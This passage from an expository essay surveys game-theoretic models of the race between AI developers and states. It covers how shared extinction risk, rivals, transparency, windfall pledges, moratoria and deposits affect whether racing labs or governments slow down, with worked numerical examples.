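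The analysis also ignores everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom says so, and in earlier work he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the comments he wrote that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, though it might be part of the correct view. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Häggström accepts that Bostrom stated the limitation but still holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, because policymakers might act on it.

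A decision-maker who cares about future people may still accept a large risk. When Jones gives future generations almost as much weight as the present one, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all later generations live longer too. This result assumes that people must use the AI now or never, and that the death rate will never improve without it. If a later and safer AI could bring the same benefits, future people would lose little by waiting for it, whereas they could lose everything if an earlier launch failed.

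### Whether developers reason this way

There is very little evidence that AI developers make this calculation. Amodei's remarks about his father's death and his own cancer show that at least one of them is thinking about longer lives. But he also says that good choices can make the risks very small, which is different from accepting a large risk to live longer. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones observes that developers acknowledge both the promise and the danger of AI. They could do that without considering their own lifespans.

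Other motives could lead to the same behaviour. Häggström thinks Amodei is probably driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives, but he infers this from Amodei's essays and offers no direct evidence for it. Bostrom notes that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence, regardless of how this affects their life expectancy.

If developers reasoned as the model suggests, those who were old or ill should want to launch sooner than young, healthy colleagues who agreed with them about the risk. A survey could test this. Anthropic's six-week delay can't show whether developers reason this way, because even a developer who cared only about his own life would wait while safety work was reducing the risk quickly enough.

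## Whether a shared risk of extinction slows a race between developers

A selfish developer with no rivals would often wait for safer AI. If the developer has rivals, waiting also gives them time to build AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team loses everything if any team causes a disaster. The teams still cut back on safety, and they cut back further the worse they think a rival's victory would be.

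Later models differ on whether the risk of a shared catastrophe slows a race at all. In one, making the catastrophe worse changes nobody's decision, while in others it can lead both sides to hold back. The difference comes mostly from what the modellers assume a rival will do when one developer stops.

### Dreading a rival's victory

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

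Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability and everyone knows it. If it chose full safety, the second team could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below its lead divided by e. If e is 1, the highest level it can choose is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. If e is 0.4, it can choose 0.75, and the risk falls to 25 percent. The second team would then have to lower its safety to 0.45 to win, and a 45 percent chance of success is worth no more to it than letting the safer team win (0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45).

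More teams usually make the race more dangerous. For example, consider a race in which capabilities range from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each team thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster (e = 1). Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

Because e measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, it should be small for somebody who would lose money if a rival won but die in a disaster. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the leader does not need to take any risk if its rival's e is 0.3 or less. Personal exposure can therefore make this race safer, unless the people in it also dread what a rival would do with the technology. Amodei's view that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first is a reason for e to be high. A team with an e of 1 is gambling for resurrection, since a disaster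 would leave it no worse off than losing would.

### How the catastrophe can cancel out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy in a race for human-level AI. His model has two players. If the system is safe, the first to deploy wins the prize and the other gets almost nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

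Suppose the prize is worth 100 units, deploying costs 10, and a system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever deploys it. Not counting the harm from a catastrophe, the leader expects to gain 50 − 10 = 40 and the follower expects to gain nothing.

| | If a catastrophe costs each player 100 | If a catastrophe costs each player 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 40 − 50 = −10 | 40 − 5,000 = −4,960 |
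| Let the rival deploy | 0 − 50 = −50 | 0 − 5,000 = −5,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 40 | 40 |

The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both rows, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The advantage of deploying first stays at 40 even if the catastrophe is a hundred times worse. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0, but neither can bring that about alone.

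Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 20 to 120 units if the catastrophe means a loss of 100, and from 20 to 10,020 if it means a loss of 10,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region because a larger prize is needed to make deploying worthwhile, not because players become more willing to deploy.

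The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because the leader collects the prize only if the system is safe. If the chance of catastrophe were 95 percent, the expected prize would be 5 units, less than the cost of deploying, so each player would prefer that the other deploy.

A nuclear standoff is different, as Tan points out, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm from a nuclear war then counts only against striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Kennedy and Khrushchev were roughly in that position in 1962. Castro, who thought an American attack was almost certain, was closer to the position of Tan's players.

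### When holding back changes the risk

The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, or nearly everything, and that the rival will deploy regardless of what the player does. Tan defends the second assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way.

Suppose instead that if one player holds back, there is some chance that the other will too. When the catastrophe costs 100 units, holding back makes sense only if that chance is above 80 percent, since it must avert an expected loss of more than 40 (0.8 × 50 = 40). When the catastrophe costs 10,000, a chance above 0.8 percent is enough (0.008 × 5,000 = 40). For a catastrophe as bad as extinction, deploying therefore makes sense only if the rival is almost certain to go ahead anyway. Someone who counts only their own death would put a lower cost on the catastrophe than someone who counts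 everybody's, so they would need a higher chance of the rival stopping to justify holding back.

The catastrophe also re-enters the calculation if the players' systems are not equally safe. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000 units, this difference adds 500 units to the advantage of deploying first. Tan calls the addition a "saviour premium" and thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their companies' speed in this way. If the rival's system were safer by the same margin, the player would have an equally strong reason to let the rival lead. But if each player believes its own system is safer, a greater fear of extinction makes both hurry.

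### Letting the rival choose

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this description. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the description is correct.

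They consider two governments that each choose between accelerating and keeping to a slower, safer pace. Both bear a shared loss, which represents the danger of rushing, only if at least one accelerates. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 units and arriving second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone arrives first three times in four. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
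|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 10: hold back | 60 | 30 |
| Shared cost of 10: accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| Shared cost of 50: hold back | 60 | −10 |
| Shared cost of 50: accelerate | 30 | 10 |

With a shared cost of 10, each country gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. With a shared cost of 50, restraint by both sides is stable, because a country that accelerates alone reduces its own payoff from 60 to 30. Acceleration by both sides is also stable, because a country that holds back alone gets −10 instead of 10. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds 20, the value of the better chance of arriving first.

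If the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 20 units more than holding back, whether the shared cost is 10 or 50. The shared cost makes no difference because the country bears it either way, as in Tan's model. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues about how to treat a rival who is certain to race, but they disagree about whether the rival's choice is still open. If it is, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 20 divided by the shared cost. This threshold is 40 percent when the cost is 50 and 4 percent when it is 500, so a worse catastrophe reduces the trust that each side needs.

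Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it implausible that a rival is certain to race, because governments can influence one another and a country that races gives others a reason to race too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the problem a trust dilemma. In their account, an American race for superintelligence assumes that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions also imply that racing is extremely dangerous for the United States. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

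### A moratorium out of self-interest

The same reasoning can support a complete stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two states could each have a selfish reason to keep to a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that a state that pauses to work on safety has no chance of causing one.

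A simplified version shows how bad the catastrophe has to be to deter racing. Suppose two states are equally matched and one that races always beats one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the moratorium has an 85% chance of winning safely and a 15% chance of catastrophe, worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. A government that thinks extinction is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good should therefore keep to the moratorium, as long as it expects its rival to do so.

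States are rarely equally advanced, and Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when they are. When one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can make a pause more attractive, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think growing fear of losing control of AI is creating more. They cite open letters from experts and opinion polls in which many people favour slowing down. These show that more people are worried, but they are weak evidence of how governments would weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of defeat.

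### Pausing while in the lead

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the leader much more control over the risk. Two firms in their model choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The danger depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing while safety research catches up. The follower adds to the danger only if it overtakes the leader.

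The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs once AI is ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can't both go on racing forever, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. In between, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by abandoning it alone.

Suppose a firm's profits grow by 40 percent a year when it develops at full speed and shrink by 20 percent a year when its rival does, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If the yearly chance of disaster is constant, the firms will race when it is below about 10 percent, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is above about 18 percent. Hubinger's estimate is about 1 percent a year, so under these assumptions firms that believed it would still race.

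However, Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the end of both firms' profits. They note that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they also cared about the losses to society. Fear of dying would have a similar effect on executives, since death would add to their losses in a disaster without increasing the rewards of racing. The thresholds of 10 and 18 percent are therefore probably too high for a company whose leaders fear for their lives.

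For hazards between the two thresholds, much depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would earn more if both slowed down, but one firm can't bring that about alone, because its rival may keep racing. They can both keep to the slower pace if each believes that the other would respond to racing by racing too. A firm may lose little by slowing down to see whether its rival does the same. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down, discovers that its rival is racing anyway, and starts racing again. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

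### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common limit on how much computing power each lab may spend on making AI more capable, if that limit were set to maximise their joint profits.

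| | If the risk at full speed is 75% | If the risk at full speed is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with three labs racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Length of the period under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |

The 48 months comes from putting the common rule for the lower risk into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Suppose the risk at full speed is 75 percent and one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, while the other two choose their own levels. The other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is a little over a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

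The model's inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose 25 percent as a lower case. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the strength of competition until the labs in the model chose to do so. The model therefore calculates what would follow if labs were racing, but can't show that they are.

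In Gan's model, no amount of competition produces the assumed pace of development when the risk is below about 12 percent. The labs would go faster than that pace even without a prize for coming first, because they are impatient and disregard each other's losses. The typical estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below that threshold.

The common rule also nearly stops capability research, cutting it from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent when the risk is 75 percent. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent. Companies or governments that agreed to a modest slowdown should therefore not expect a risk anywhere near 5.8 percent.

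Labs in Gan's model race because they compete for the prize for coming first and because each ignores what its rivals would lose in a catastrophe. The share of the extra risk attributed to each cause depends on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the share due to competition for the prize is 65 percent when the risk is 75 percent and 44 percent when the risk is 25 percent.

Cutting the risk from 75 to 57 percent would leave it far above 5.8 percent, but it would raise everyone's chance of survival from 25 to 43 percent, including that of the person who stopped. Someone who valued his life far above his company would stop even if no rival followed. The labs in the model keep going because, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they count a catastrophe only as lost business. Fear of death could therefore change a decision in this race if a single lab really does control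 that much of the risk and the company doesn't replace the frightened director.

### Which model fits the AI race

One lab's control over the danger depends partly on how many rivals it has and how close they are. A company with a long lead could pause to give safety research time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's model fits better if several companies are level and each system is a separate source of danger. But if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system and nothing will stop it, the lab faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, as Tan describes. Amodei describes a gap of a few months between American companies, which leaves the leader little time to use a pause.

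The size of the prize matters as much as the size of the catastrophe. If the leader in the example used to explain the cancellation had to give the follower 40 percent of the prize, each would expect 20 units before counting the catastrophe. If the follower's share were any larger, each would rather the other went first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination over everyone else. If they are right, developers have less reason to hurry than Tan assumes. But a developer's decision depends more on how large he believes the prize is than on its true size, and many people in the industry talk as though everything depends on coming first.

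Companies could make the prize smaller by agreeing beforehand to give part of it away. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.3 ahead of a rival and e was 1. If all teams pledge half the prize to good causes, and value these donations 60 percent as much as money they win for themselves, the leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48, which lowers the risk of disaster from 70 to 52 percent. Bova and colleagues find that firms have most to gain from joining such an agreement when the race is most dangerous, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

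The models seem to conflict about whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. For two teams with an e of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50 percent risk of disaster if nobody knows how capable any team is, and 67 percent if everybody does. Each team in their model chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting safety.

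Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond later, and the danger is secrecy, which lets a firm build up a lead before its rival notices. In the example with profits growing by 40 percent a year, suppose owners discount future profits by 30 percent a year. If the hazard is about 14 percent a year, pacing can survive even if firms keep new models hidden for about three years. If the hazard is just over 10 percent, a delay of more than about six months is enough to undermine pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay.

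Seeing rivals' progress may help early in a race and do harm near the end. As Tan points out, a company that can see its rivals are years behind has time to work on safety. But a company that sees a rival about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system. Gan considers a more extreme openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

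In most of these models, it would help if rivals could check each other's promises. Abraham and colleagues think that the United States and China could cooperate only if each could verify what the other was doing, since each would accelerate if it suspected the other of accelerating. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed fails because each lab gains by breaking it. The White House Accord, which limits nobody's speed, would not slow the race in that model either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace without any contract if the danger is great enough. If the danger is between the model's two thresholds, each firm must also be able to notice fairly soon when the other speeds up. Above the higher threshold, the slower pace can last however long it takes them to notice.

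Governments could also make unsafe deployment expensive for the company responsible. Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to come first because nobody could collect a fine after an extinction. Only the leader would lose money, so the penalty wouldn't cancel out. To deter deployment as much as the danger warrants, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which for extinction is more than any company or government owns. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.
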